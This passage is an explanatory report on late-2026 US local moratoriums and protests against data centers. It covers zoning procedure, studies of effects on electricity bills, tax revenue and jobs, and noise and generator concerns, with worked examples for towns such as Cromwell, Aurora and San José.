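# Local moratoriums and protests against data centers in the United States, late 2026

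## Data centers, local zoning and the disputes of late 2026

In the second half of 2026, residents of many American towns and cities pressed their local governments to stop or delay new data centers, the buildings full of servers that run websites, company software and artificial intelligence (AI). They usually asked for a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to accepting or approving applications for one kind of development. Cromwell in Connecticut, Aurora in Colorado and San José in California each adopted one between mid-November and early December. Residents objected to noise, air pollution, and water and electricity use, and often to learning about a project so late. These disputes are mostly fought through zoning, the local rules on what an owner may build on each piece of land and under what conditions, so the outcome depends largely on who makes zoning decisions and when.

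### What a data center is, and why AI needs larger ones

A data center houses servers together with the power supply and cooling they need. When someone streams a film or asks a chatbot a question, a server in such a building processes the request and returns the result. A 2021 Connecticut tax incentive defines data centers as facilities that house servers "to centralize the storage, management, and dissemination of data and information", according to The Day's *Data center agreement proposed for land south of I-95 in Groton* (2022). That definition covers both a modest server building for one insurance company and a campus of a dozen halls, though most of the disputes are over campuses.

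AI has made data centers larger. AI models run on chips that do many calculations at once, and training a large model takes thousands of these chips wired together to work on one job, which is much easier if they are close to one another. Each chip draws far more power than an ordinary server processor, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that the building has to get rid of. Pennello (2026) reported in *New England's old buildings and old data centers could be upgraded* that owners can refit existing buildings and older data centers with the power and cooling that AI chips need. But the largest projects are built on open or industrial land, where a developer can plan the power supply from the start.

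The largest data centers, which the industry calls "hyperscale", usually serve one big technology company each and draw tens to hundreds of megawatts. A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and a data center's stated size is usually the most megawatts it can draw. The electricity it uses over time is measured in megawatt-hours. One megawatt-hour is the electricity used by drawing one megawatt for one hour.

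Take a 200 MW site that runs on average at 85 percent of its maximum, which is plausible for machines that work day and night. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

200 MW × 0.85 × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.49 million megawatt-hours a year

The average US home used 10,791 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2022, according to the US Energy Information Administration. At that rate, the site would use as much electricity as about 140,000 homes. This number is rounded because average household use varies slightly from year to year, mostly with the weather. As a rule of thumb, one megawatt of steady demand equals the average use of about 800 homes.

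A hyperscale data center can need as much electricity as 80,000 households, according to experts cited by the CT Mirror, a nonprofit news site in Connecticut. That is about 100 MW of steady demand, and several current proposals are well above it. A data center in Pittsburg, California, could expand from 99 to 500 MW, according to *East Bay Official Says She's Gotten Death Threats* (Maxwell, 2026). A listing on the property marketplace LoopNet advertises a 300 MW campus on 130 acres in Cromwell, with room to grow past 500 MW, though it may not be the same project that residents protested in December. The largest of these proposals is in Delaware City, Delaware, where developers have submitted plans for 11 buildings with 6 million square feet of floor space and a demand of 1.2 gigawatts (1,200 MW), according to WHYY's *Delaware data center proposal continues to face public opposition*. Running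 at 85 percent of that demand, the campus would use as much electricity as more than 800,000 homes.

### Who decides whether one goes up

Local governments make most of the decisions, using powers their states give them. A project usually goes first to the planning commission, a local board that reviews projects and recommends or adopts zoning rules. Some places call it a planning board or a planning and zoning commission. In many Connecticut towns the commission writes the zoning rules, but in most cities it only advises an elected council, which has the final vote. New Haven, for example, sent a proposed moratorium first to its City Plan Commission and then to its Board of Alders, the city's elected legislature (Hartford Business Journal, *New Haven weighs 12-month moratorium on data center development*). Many smaller New England communities have no mayor or city council and instead use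 town meeting, where voters or their elected representatives adopt local laws directly. Outside city limits, the county's elected board decides.

The state sets the limits of what a town may do, and it may also require its own permit. In Waterford, Connecticut, the developer NE Edge wanted to build about 1.5 million square feet of data center space beside the Millstone nuclear plant and take power directly from it. The Hartford Business Journal reported that the Connecticut Siting Council, a state board that rules on energy facilities, refused a necessary boundary change in January 2024, effectively halting the plan.

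The utility has to work out whether its lines and substations can carry the new load and what upgrades the developer should pay for. It may also put the developer on a large-load tariff, a price and contract for very large users that is meant to keep their costs off other customers' bills. State regulators approve those prices, usually in proceedings that few neighbors of a site hear about. Some developers plan to generate much of their own power. The Cromwell listing on LoopNet advertises access to three interstate gas pipelines, which would feed fuel cells on the site.

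### From land purchase to building permit

The order differs from state to state, and developers often run several steps at once. An ordinary approval goes roughly like this:

1. The developer secures the land, often through an option or a contract that depends on later approvals. Between private parties this can happen in secret, and residents have no say. In Bow, New Hampshire, the public learned of talks about a possible large data center in August 2026 because a state official disclosed them, according to Dario (2026), in *As Bow considers data center moratorium, what we know (and don't)*. It is different if the town owns the land. When Killingly, Connecticut, voted on August 8 to sell a vacant parcel to NE Edge for about $5 million, residents had until August 27 to file an objection, as Data Center Dynamics' *NE Edge acquires land parcel in Connecticut* notes.

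2. The developer may negotiate a contract with the local government over payments, noise limits or other conditions. In Groton, Connecticut, in 2022 such an agreement had to come before anything else. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compares ten of these contracts in its guide for local governments, *Before Breaking Ground*. Residents can speak if the council takes its vote in an open meeting, but by then the two sides have usually settled the terms.

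3. The developer checks the zoning. If the rules don't allow a data center on the site, the developer must ask for a change, and that normally requires a public hearing. This is the residents' best opportunity, because elected officials have wide freedom to refuse a zoning change. It can also come very early. In Wallingford, Connecticut, a developer asked for the change first and planned to return with building plans only if it passed, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Data center proposed for Wallingford Connecticut*. So people had to argue about a campus whose details nobody had yet shared.

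4. The planning commission, or its staff, reviews the site plan: the layout, traffic, drainage, noise and so on. A wetlands board may review it too, and in California so may the officials in charge of environmental review. If the project needs a special permit, residents usually get another hearing, although the commission now has to tie any refusal to standards in the local code. If the zoning already allows the project, there may be no hearing at all. Gilroy, a city south of San José, had a process that let an Amazon data center through without public input, and the council adopted a temporary ban in September 2026 while it worked on a fix, as Albanese (2026), in *Gilroy council approves temporary ban on new data centers*, reported.

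5. The developer obtains whatever state permits the project needs, along with a connection agreement from the utility. Residents can comment in state proceedings, if they know about them.

6. The building department issues a building permit. Its staff check the drawings against the construction code, and residents have no formal chance to speak.

Some of the votes that move a data center forward look routine. In April 2026 the supervisors of Imperial County, California, approved a plan to combine several tracts of land. That vote cleared a major hurdle for a data center of nearly one million square feet, according to CalMatters' *This million-square-foot data center would be the biggest in the state* (2026).

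This sequence is also why so many protests come late. Pittsburg approved its data center in 2024. More than 300 residents came to a council meeting to oppose it in June 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Hundreds show up at Pittsburg City Council meeting opposing data center development* (2026). By then, a developer may have a vested right, a legal right to hold the government to the rules in force at an earlier date.

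### What a moratorium does to that sequence

A moratorium keeps new projects out of the process, mainly at steps 3 and 4. New Haven's proposal would bar city departments from accepting or approving applications for 12 months, including applications to convert existing buildings. Denver's one-year moratorium stops the city from accepting and processing new zoning permits and site development plans. It does not affect a CoreSite data center already under construction, but it blocks two more buildings that the company had planned for the same campus (Bhakta, 2026, *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*). Charlotte, North Carolina, similarly allowed projects approved before June 8, 2026 to continue, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

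Many moratoriums apply only to data centers above a certain size. In Mattoon, Illinois, the threshold is 21,780 square feet (half an acre), which the City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes as small next to hyperscale projects. The moratorium therefore covers nearly any data center a large technology company would want to build.

Local governments nearly always say they adopt moratoriums to gain time to write permanent rules. A ban, by contrast, lasts until the government repeals it. East Lyme, Connecticut, adopted a ban in October 2026, before anyone had proposed a data center there (Moritz and Lockhart, 2026, *Across Connecticut, anxiety fuels data center backlash*). The chairwoman of its zoning commission had pointed out that the town could always reverse it. The practical difference is that a government with a ban must act to let data centers in,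 while one whose moratorium has expired must act to keep them out.

### Where the disputes stood in early December

Three of the places in the table adopted pauses within about two and a half weeks of one another. San José's council went first, on November 17 (Menconi, 2026, *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*), and Aurora's followed on November 23 (Harford, 2026, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*). Cromwell, Connecticut, acted after hundreds of residents turned out to oppose what would be the state's largest data center (Moritz, 2026, *Cromwell enacts six month moratorium on data centers*). The proposed center is at least 60 times bigger than any now running in the state, according to Pennello (2026, *Cromwell passes data center moratorium*).

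Cities in Contra Costa County, an industrial area northeast of San Francisco, had acted earlier. KQED's *‘In the Shadow of a Refinery’* reports that Oakley adopted the Bay Area's first moratorium and its first permanent ban. Richmond and Pittsburg adopted pauses in the fall, while officials in neighboring Brentwood had only expressed interest in regulating data centers.

Bow and Northampton, Massachusetts, had discussed moratoriums but not adopted them when the reports in the table appeared. The Northampton report, *Northampton City Council considers data center moratorium* (Feyre, 2026), is from September and is the oldest entry.

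| Place | Who decides | Action | Length | Project or trigger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cromwell, Connecticut | Planning and Zoning Commission | Pause adopted; hearing December 3, 2026 | Six months | Hyperscale proposal, the largest in the state | Moritz; Pennello |
| Aurora, Colorado | City Council | Pause adopted November 23, 2026 | Through September 2027 | Proposal by Vantage Data Centers | Harford |
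| San José, California | City Council | Pause adopted November 17, 2026 | Until new standards pass | Worry that projects would win approval before the standards | Menconi |
| Contra Costa County, California | Each city's council | Oakley: pause in April, ban in November 2026. Richmond: pause in September. Pittsburg: pause in October | Pittsburg: 45 days. Oakley's ban: no end date | Oakley: industrial plan that might include data centers. Richmond: no proposal. Pittsburg: Avaio Perseus project | KQED |
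| Bow, New Hampshire | Town | Pause under consideration, December 2, 2026 | None in force | Talks about a large data center; protest over reuse of a former coal plant | Dario |
| Northampton, Massachusetts | City Council | Pause under consideration, September 10, 2026 | None in force at that date | Earlier council discussions | Feyre |

The lengths of the moratoriums reflect different intentions. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, recommends at least 180 days in *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, so that residents have time to learn about the new rules and help write them. Cromwell's six months roughly meet that recommendation, and Aurora's ten months exceed it. Pittsburg's moratorium, which the city approved unanimously on October 26, lasts only 45 days (Quintana, 2026, *Pittsburg approves 45-day data center moratorium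 amidst heated pushback*). San José did not intend to pause for 180 days either. The city had been drafting standards since the summer, and KQED expected the pause to last a few weeks (*San José Could Pause Data Center Approvals Until New Rules Take Effect*). The council scheduled its vote on the standards for December 8, according to KQED's *San José Council to Vote on Controversial Data Center Rules*.

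A moratorium does not settle what happens to the project that provoked it. Harford (2026), in *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations*, reported that Vantage gave up its proposed site in Aurora, while a Microsoft data center is going ahead despite the moratorium. Hughes (2026), in *Pittsburg approves 45-day moratorium on data centers amid public backlash*, reported that Pittsburg's pause covers future construction phases, though residents had asked the city to halt the Avaio Perseus project itself.

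## Electricity bills, tax revenue and jobs

At data center hearings, residents say they expect their electricity bills to rise, while developers promise property tax revenue and jobs. Economists have studied the effect on bills closely, and their results range from a modest saving to an increase of several dollars a month. There is less evidence on taxes and jobs, and much of it comes from companies and their trade groups.

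### How a data center can raise other people's bills

Most American households buy power at prices that a public regulator approves. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, describe the usual calculation for investor-owned utilities. (Columbia University published their review, with support from Google's philanthropic arm.)

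allowed yearly revenue = (investment − depreciation) × approved rate of return + operating costs

When a utility builds lines or a power plant for a data center, its investment goes up, and so does the revenue it may collect from customers. The state commission decides how much of that revenue comes from households, businesses and industry.

A data center often pays for its direct connection, such as a dedicated substation. But a very large load can also require new transmission lines or power plants farther away. Rivera Rivota and colleagues summarize a report arguing that utilities often label this construction as reliability projects, which lets them charge all their customers for it. In 2024, customers in seven states of the mid-Atlantic grid region paid $4.3 billion for transmission projects that connected data centers, according to another analysis in their review. One Meta data center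 needs about $3 billion of new power plants and lines, according to Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025).

Some data centers also buy power under private contracts. Martin and Peskoe argue in *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill* that utilities offer discounts to attract technology companies and use their monopolies to shift the cost to the public. Many of these contracts are confidential, so consumer advocates often can't check whether a data center pays its share of the costs.

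Bills also rise through the wholesale market, where many utilities buy their electricity. The grid operator runs the cheapest power plants first and adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The last plant it needs sets the price for all of them. A large new user can therefore raise the price of electricity for everyone else, even if it pays for every wire it needs.

The clearest case is PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 mostly mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which power plants sell a promise to be available in a future year. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024 to $334 for 2027, and it would have reached nearly $530 without a temporary cap, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. PJM fell 5.6 percentage points short of its reserve capacity target in the 2027/28 auction. It blamed both a surge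 in data center load and supply chain problems.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that data centers account for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction, and for $29.4 billion over the last four. In the first half of 2026, they added $11.11 to a total wholesale cost of $114.50 per megawatt-hour. That estimate counts only capacity costs and, as Utility Dive (2026) pointed out, leaves out any effect data centers had on the price of energy itself or on transmission, so the full effect could well be larger.

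About $6.2 billion of the cost of PJM's December 2025 capacity auction came from data centers that developers had not built but might open by the delivery year, Utility Dive reported. If some of them never open, households will still have paid for the capacity. New power plants may be slow to bring prices down. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi et al., 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, finds that constraints outside the market keep developers from adding supply fast enough. It cites PJM's forecast that summer peak demand will grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030.

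### How it can lower them

Poles, wires and substations cost much the same to own whether people use them heavily or lightly. At three in the morning, most of their capacity is unused. If a data center buys a lot of electricity at such hours and the existing equipment can carry it, the utility can spread its fixed costs over more sales, and the price per kilowatt-hour falls.

Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite a study of large data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi. It estimated that a typical 100 MW site paid $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. Regulated utilities can collect only a fixed total, so such a surplus reduces what other customers owe. The study also estimated that each gigawatt of new data centers could cut average household bills at PG&E, the main utility in northern California, by 1 to 2 percent.

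PG&E has about 10 gigawatts of data centers in its pipeline, and Rivera Rivota and colleagues multiply the saving per gigawatt by that figure to get a total of more than 10 percent. That seems optimistic. The first gigawatt is cheap to serve because the grid has spare capacity, but much of that capacity would probably be gone by the tenth. They add that the savings depend on regulators making data centers pay up front for their own upgrades.

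### The same $300 million under different rules

If a utility serves a million average homes and spends $300 million on lines and substations for a 200 MW data center, the investment comes to $300 per home. The utility would recover that money over decades, with a return for its investors. If the return, depreciation and upkeep come to 10 percent of the investment in an early year, or $30 million, and the homes pay all of it, each home pays $30 that year, or $2.50 a month.

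If the utility instead adds the same charge to every kilowatt-hour it sells, the data center pays about 12 percent of the cost, because it uses about 12 percent of the utility's electricity when running at 85 percent of its maximum.

On a large-load tariff that charges $12.50 a month per kilowatt, the data center would pay the utility $30 million a year if it used all of the 200 MW it reserved. The tariff needs a minimum payment because the data center might use much less. AEP Ohio, a utility that introduced such a tariff in 2025, makes data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the energy they sign up for, even if they use less, according to the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group. The last two rows of the table show the effect of an 85 percent minimum when the data center uses only half of what it reserved.

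| Arrangement | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year | Each home pays per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes carry the whole cost | $0 | $30 million | $2.50 |
| Same charge on every kilowatt-hour | $3.6 million | $26.4 million | $2.20 |
| Large-load tariff, full use | $30 million | $0 | $0 |
| Large-load tariff without a minimum, half use | $15 million | $15 million | $1.25 |
| Large-load tariff with an 85 percent minimum, half use | $25.5 million | $4.5 million | $0.38 |

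The minimum protects other customers only while the contract lasts. If the lines last 40 years and the data center leaves after 15, the utility must still recover $187.5 million of the original cost from its remaining customers. The length of the contract and the fee for leaving early therefore matter about as much as the price.

A tariff like this one also does not address wholesale prices. Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take data centers out of the regular capacity auction and hold a separate one for them, so that they pay for their own capacity. Seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge in March 2026 to protect ratepayers, but the pledge does not change how commissions or grid operators divide costs.

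### What the price studies found

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centers lowered residential electricity prices for the average customer by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. This is the most favorable result for data centers. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute.

Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers may choose states where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of highway planned for each state in the 1947 interstate plan to predict where data centers would be built. Nobody drew that plan with electricity prices in mind, so if prices fell where it predicted more data centers, the data centers probably caused the drop. Highway length predicts data center growth only loosely, although the researchers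 used a statistical test that allows for this. It might also be linked to electricity prices in some other way, for example if states with long highways also have long power lines to maintain, and no test can fully rule that out. Watten and colleagues also warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect.

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The study linked the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 to the prices and investments of individual utilities. It found that residential prices rose by 2.1 percent and average prices by 2.7 percent. At investor-owned utilities, average prices rose by 5.6 percent. The effect on average prices was smaller where data centers led to fuller use of the grid, which is consistent with the fixed-cost argument.

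A third team, Rana, Kaps and Netessine of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, examined 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them. They estimated what prices would have been without the capacity added between 2020 and 2025. Data centers raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. The residential figure is about 4 percent of the total increase over the period, so nearly all of the rise in household prices had other causes. The increases came with colocation centers, which rent space to other companies. The team found no discernible increase from data centers belonging to the big technology companies. (Netessine had a part-time role at Amazon until April 2026, though the companies did not fund the research.)

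In New Jersey, which is part of PJM, Rutgers researchers compared electricity bills across utilities, the level at which regulators set prices, and found no statistically significant effect from data centers. They estimated that data centers either raised bills by 35 cents a month or lowered them by $2, depending on how they weighted households (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). In *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?*, Tuvel (2026) answers "mostly not yet."

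Cornell researchers Feng and You estimated that data centers paid 38 percent of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs linked to their growth in 2025, and that the rest fell largely on residents. Their estimate, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), used data on about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers on four large grids. Lower-income, rural households carried a disproportionate share of the costs, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*.

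Forecasts are worse for households than the findings of most studies of past prices. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled 371 projects announced in Texas, with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In a representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 68 percent of the increase coming from wholesale prices. The increase was 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants near the data centers, and 1.87 cents when data centers paid no share of transmission costs. A study in *Environmental Research Letters*, reported by Fortune (2026), projects that wholesale costs will rise nationwide by 6 to 29 percent by 2030, mainly because of data centers.

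The table converts these results to a monthly bill for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, slightly more than the US average. For studies that give percentages, it uses the average July 2026 price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, a preliminary federal figure reported in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The New Jersey row gives the study's own household bill estimates.

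| Study | Place and period | What it estimates | Monthly effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2019–2024 | Retail prices | About −$11 |
| Meeks and colleagues | US utilities, 2010–2024 | Retail prices | About +$4 |
| Rana and colleagues, in Nordqvist | 42 US utilities, 2020–2025 | Retail prices | +$1.70 |
| New Jersey State Policy Lab | New Jersey | Household bills | +$0.35 or −$2.00, neither clearly different from zero |
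| Monitoring Analytics | PJM, first half of 2026 | Wholesale capacity costs | About +$11 if utilities pass on all of it |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, model for 2030 | Household costs | About +$16 |

### Why the numbers differ

Timing is part of the explanation, because a study that ends in 2024 misses the period that worries people most. Through 2024 many grids had spare capacity, so new electricity sales helped pay for existing equipment. The large increases in PJM's capacity price came later. Nationally, residential prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

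A study's results also depend on which customers it compares. PJM's capacity auctions raise costs across a whole region, including for households far from any data center. If every New Jersey utility pays more, comparing them with each other will show little difference. So the Rutgers result and the market monitor's estimate can both be right.

Feng and You estimate that data centers raised wholesale electricity prices in the southern Bay Area by almost 20 percent in 2025, while the study of PG&E projects that they will lower household bills. Wholesale electricity is only part of a California bill. Customers also pay for the grid, and wildfire costs alone come to about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center could raise the price of energy and still leave households better off if it paid enough of those other costs. San José residents would need estimates of both effects for their own utility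 to know which is larger.

The findings of Watten and colleagues and Meeks and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Both studies examine residential retail prices over overlapping years, but one found that those prices rose and the other that they fell. One compares states and the other compares utilities, which might explain some of the difference, but at least one estimate is probably wrong about the typical household. In *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, a presentation for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Wiser (2025) said "It could go either way." That still looks right for the years before 2025, but for regions already short of generating capacity, the evidence now points toward higher bills.

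The main places in these disputes, Cromwell, Aurora, San José and Bow, are all outside PJM, so its figures don't apply to them directly. Hyperscale data centers contributed little to New England's sharp rise in electricity prices. Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute Maine's increase largely to old equipment, new transmission and storm repairs. But most New England states have investor-owned utilities and competitive power markets, and Meeks and colleagues found that data centers had larger effects in both settings. Aurora's utility, Xcel Energy, owns many of its power plants, so the effect on bills there depends heavily on how Colorado's utility commission divides the cost of new ones.

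A moratorium is a poor way to protect electricity bills in any of these places. If the Cromwell developer moved to another Connecticut town, Cromwell's residents would still buy power from the same regional market. State commissions and grid operators, rather than planning boards, can change who pays. The host town can influence what it gets in return for a data center, which for most towns means tax revenue.

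### How much tax a town collects

The main argument for accepting a data center is that it can be worth more than all the other property in a small town combined and adds no children to the local schools. This argument is reasonable, but much of the value is in the servers, which lose value quickly and which many states exempt from tax.

A town that taxes property at 1 percent of its value would collect $10 million in the first year from a $1 billion project with $300 million of buildings and $700 million of servers and other equipment. If the equipment fell to a fifth of its original value after five years and the owner hadn't replaced it, the town would collect $4.4 million. If the state exempted the equipment, the town would collect $3 million from the start. A developer could honestly advertise the $10 million figure even if the town would mostly collect $3 million a year.

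Tax rules vary a lot between states. Gopalakrishnan (2026) reported in *Tax relief or environmental threat?* that New Hampshire towns tax land and buildings but generally not business equipment, which limits the tax relief that some Bow residents hope for. Connecticut's 2021 incentive can exempt a large data center from local property tax for 20 years or more, and the town negotiates a fee instead. In a town like Cromwell, that fee could therefore matter more than the tax rate. Aurora, by contrast, has banned tax incentives for data centers.

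Virginia has the longest record with data centers. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that the industry supplied between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue in five localities with established data centers. The state's sales tax exemption saved data center companies about $928 million in fiscal 2023. A project can therefore be much better for a county's finances than for the state's, because the state gives up sales tax revenue.

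Supporters often point to Quincy, a farming town of fewer than 10,000 people in central Washington, where Microsoft built a data center well before the AI boom. CBS News' *Microsoft data center in Washington state brings "a kind of boom"* (November 2026) describes the result, along with Microsoft's pledges to host communities. Quincy shows that a data center can do a small town a lot of good, but it is an unusually favorable case because it has cheap hydropower from nearby dams and few residents to share the revenue. The same tax payment would make little difference to the budget of San José, which has about a million people.

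More of the next proposals may go to places like Quincy. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber expect siting disputes to concentrate increasingly in the least densely populated communities. Those places stand to gain the most tax revenue per resident, but they tend to have the fewest staff to check a developer's forecast. Turman (2026), in *Brewer residents say no amount of tax money*, reported that some residents of Brewer, Maine, don't want a data center for any amount of tax revenue. The city is considering rule changes that could allow one.

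### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

*The High Costs of the Cloud*, published by Dollars & Sense, quotes a report by the American Edge Project, a technology industry group, that calls data centers "job engines" employing electricians, construction crews and engineers. This is fair for construction. According to JLARC, a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has around 1,500 workers on site at the busiest point. Work on a large campus built in phases can last for years, though many of the specialists may live elsewhere.

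Once it opens, the same building employs about 50 people full time, roughly half through contractors. These can be good jobs, but they are few for the size of the investment. If the $1 billion project above had 50 permanent workers and the state exempted its equipment, the town would give up $7 million in the first year, or $140,000 per job. Most towns would do better to judge a data center on its tax payments and treat the permanent jobs as a minor benefit.

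### What to ask for before accepting a forecast

A single figure for "annual tax revenue" is nearly useless. Before a town relies on one, it should ask the developer for the following, in writing:

- A forecast for each year over at least 15 years, with separate lines for land, buildings and equipment, and the assumptions about how fast the equipment loses value and when the owner will replace it.
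- Every state and local exemption the project will apply for, and the forecast with those exemptions included.
- A guaranteed minimum payment that the company owes even if it builds late, builds only one hall out of six, or leaves the servers out. This is the tax version of the minimum in a large-load tariff.
- The number of permanent jobs on site, how many are with contractors, and what the company owes if it falls short.
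- The added cost of fire protection, roads and water. The town should also work out for itself whether a larger tax base would reduce its state school aid, which happens in many states.
- The electricity contract or tariff, as far as the utility can release it. Nordqvist suggests asking about expected demand, timing and backup arrangements, and about who pays if the data center uses less power than planned.

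The town should have someone other than the developer check the answers, preferably at the developer's expense, before it votes on the zoning change, because it loses most of its bargaining power afterward.

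## Noise, generator exhaust and water use

A town that likes a developer's tax offer still has to consider the site's neighbors, who will hear the cooling equipment, breathe the generator exhaust and perhaps share a water system with the site. Unlike electricity prices, these harms are largely within a local government's control. It can set permit conditions or adopt standards like the ones San José has been drafting.

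### Noise at the property line

Most data center noise comes from cooling equipment. Fans, chillers and cooling towers run day and night, usually on the roof or beside the building. Diesel generators add to the noise during tests and power cuts.

Decibels (dB) measure sound on a logarithmic scale. An increase of 10 dB means ten times the intensity, which people hear as roughly twice as loud, according to *Integrating noise as a risk factor in studies of Alzheimer's disease*. Sound from a small source spreads out as it travels, so its level falls with distance:

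level at distance d = level at 50 feet − 20 × log₁₀(d ÷ 50 feet)

Noise drops by about 6 dB each time the distance from its source doubles. A cooling unit that measures 70 dB at 50 feet would measure about 64 dB at 100 feet, 58 dB at 200 feet and 52 dB at 400 feet.

The Connecticut Department of Environmental Protection's *Control of Noise* (2015) limits nighttime noise from industrial land to 51 dB where it reaches residential land, so this one unit would be slightly too loud at 400 feet. Ten units close together would be 10 dB louder and would have to be about 1,400 feet away to meet the limit. The campus advertised in Cromwell covers 130 acres, which would be about 2,400 feet across if it were square. Ten units in the middle would produce between 52 and 53 dB at the property line, where inspectors measure noise, and a large campus can have hundreds of units. This calculation leaves out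 walls and hills, which can reduce the noise a lot. Still, a hyperscale site probably can't rely on distance alone to meet the limit.

It is unclear whether a data center's night noise limit should be 51 dB or 45 dB. Connecticut classifies land by its actual use, and its commercial class, which has the 45 dB limit, includes communication and most business services. Neighbors could argue that a data center belongs in that class. The Town of Cromwell (1994) classifies land by zoning instead, so a data center on industrial land would get the 51 dB limit. But a town's noise ordinance must be at least as strict as the state's, according to Connecticut DEEP's *Noise Pollution Control*. Cromwell would do well to settle this before a developer designs the cooling.

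Enforcement is weak too. Cromwell's fine starts at $50 and doubles each day up to $400, so a full year of fines would total at most about $146,000, which the owner of a billion-dollar campus could easily afford. Both the town and the state exempt noise from emergencies, and the state also exempts a utility's substation on someone else's land. Residents can still sue an owner for nuisance even if the site complies with the state's limits.

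### Why a hum within the limit can bother people

Connecticut's main noise limits, like most in the US, use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which discount low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. That is reasonable for judging loudness, but walls block low frequencies poorly, so a hum can remain audible indoors even when the walls block most other noise.

*Great Oaks Sound Monitoring* (Nelson, 2025) reports a 55-hertz tone, a very low hum, at all times and at every location measured near a data center in Prince William County, Virginia. The tone was about 51 dB outdoors. A typical house reduces sound at that pitch by only about 12 dB, leaving 39 dB inside. After A-weighting, that is 14 dBA, far below the 30 dBA that Nelson gives as the recommended maximum for sleep. Nelson still judged the hum likely to be audible indoors and potentially annoying.

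Cromwell has separate limits for low frequencies, but this 55-hertz tone would meet those too. The town allows 67 dB at night in the band that contains it. The limit for noise with a prominent tone is stricter, at 46 dBA, but the table that defines such tones starts at 100 hertz, so it doesn't cover this one.

Nelson's results only partly support the neighbors. Most of the sound was traffic, and the data center seemed to add only 2 to 4 dB at low frequencies, which kept it within the criteria. The worst violation was a 90-hertz tone that Nelson had been told came from a train yard. The county's ordinance relies on a single spot measurement, which could not separate the data center's noise from traffic. A town that expects a data center should therefore measure background noise at low frequencies over several days before construction.

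Data centers that generate their own power can be much noisier for people living nearby. WPLN News (2026) interviewed Jason Haley, who lives near dozens of gas turbines that power Elon Musk's AI data centers in Southaven, Mississippi. Haley said the noise was constant, that he ran box fans to cover it and that he had lost sleep. Gregory Miller, a noise consultant quoted in the Acoustical Society of America's *Helping Noisy Data Centers Fit Into Residential Neighborhoods* (2025), said that power generation is often at least as noisy as the data center it serves.

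It is less clear how much this noise harms health. Mathias Basner, a sleep researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told WPLN News that when people in laboratory studies were exposed to noise, they woke briefly, their blood pressure and heart rate rose, and they didn't remember it the next morning. But the best long-term evidence comes from roads, railways and airports, whose noise rises and falls. For low-frequency noise, *Subjective Complaints and Coping Strategies of Individuals with Reported Low-Frequency Noise Perceptions* found that the share of people reporting sleep problems ranged from 13 to 89 percent across surveys. Laboratory results also conflict, with only one of two similar experiments finding an effect on the stress hormone cortisol after waking.

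Some residents also worry about infrasound, which is too low-pitched for most people to hear. The City of Linn Valley's *Noise & Infrasound* says it is inaccurate to claim as established fact that ordinary data center infrasound makes neighbors sick. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the noise a "poorly characterized exposure", which seems right. Complaints of annoyance are credible, but hardly anyone has taken the measurements needed to support claims about particular illnesses.

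Developers can reduce the noise by choosing quieter equipment and putting it on the side away from homes. Miller's team also recommends barriers, thick walls around power plants, and resonators, which absorb sound at chosen low frequencies. Barriers block fan whine better than a hum, because a hum's longer sound waves bend over the top. A permit that sets limits for each frequency band, indoors as well as at the property line, would address the hum more directly than a lower dBA limit.

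### Diesel generators

Large data centers usually have enough diesel generators to keep running if the grid fails. An Amazon site in Manassas, Virginia, has 93, each rated at 2.5 MW, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. The generators' exhaust contains carbon monoxide, soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form ozone and fine particles. Williams Mullen's *Frequently Asked Air Questions* also lists hazardous compounds such as formaldehyde and benzene.

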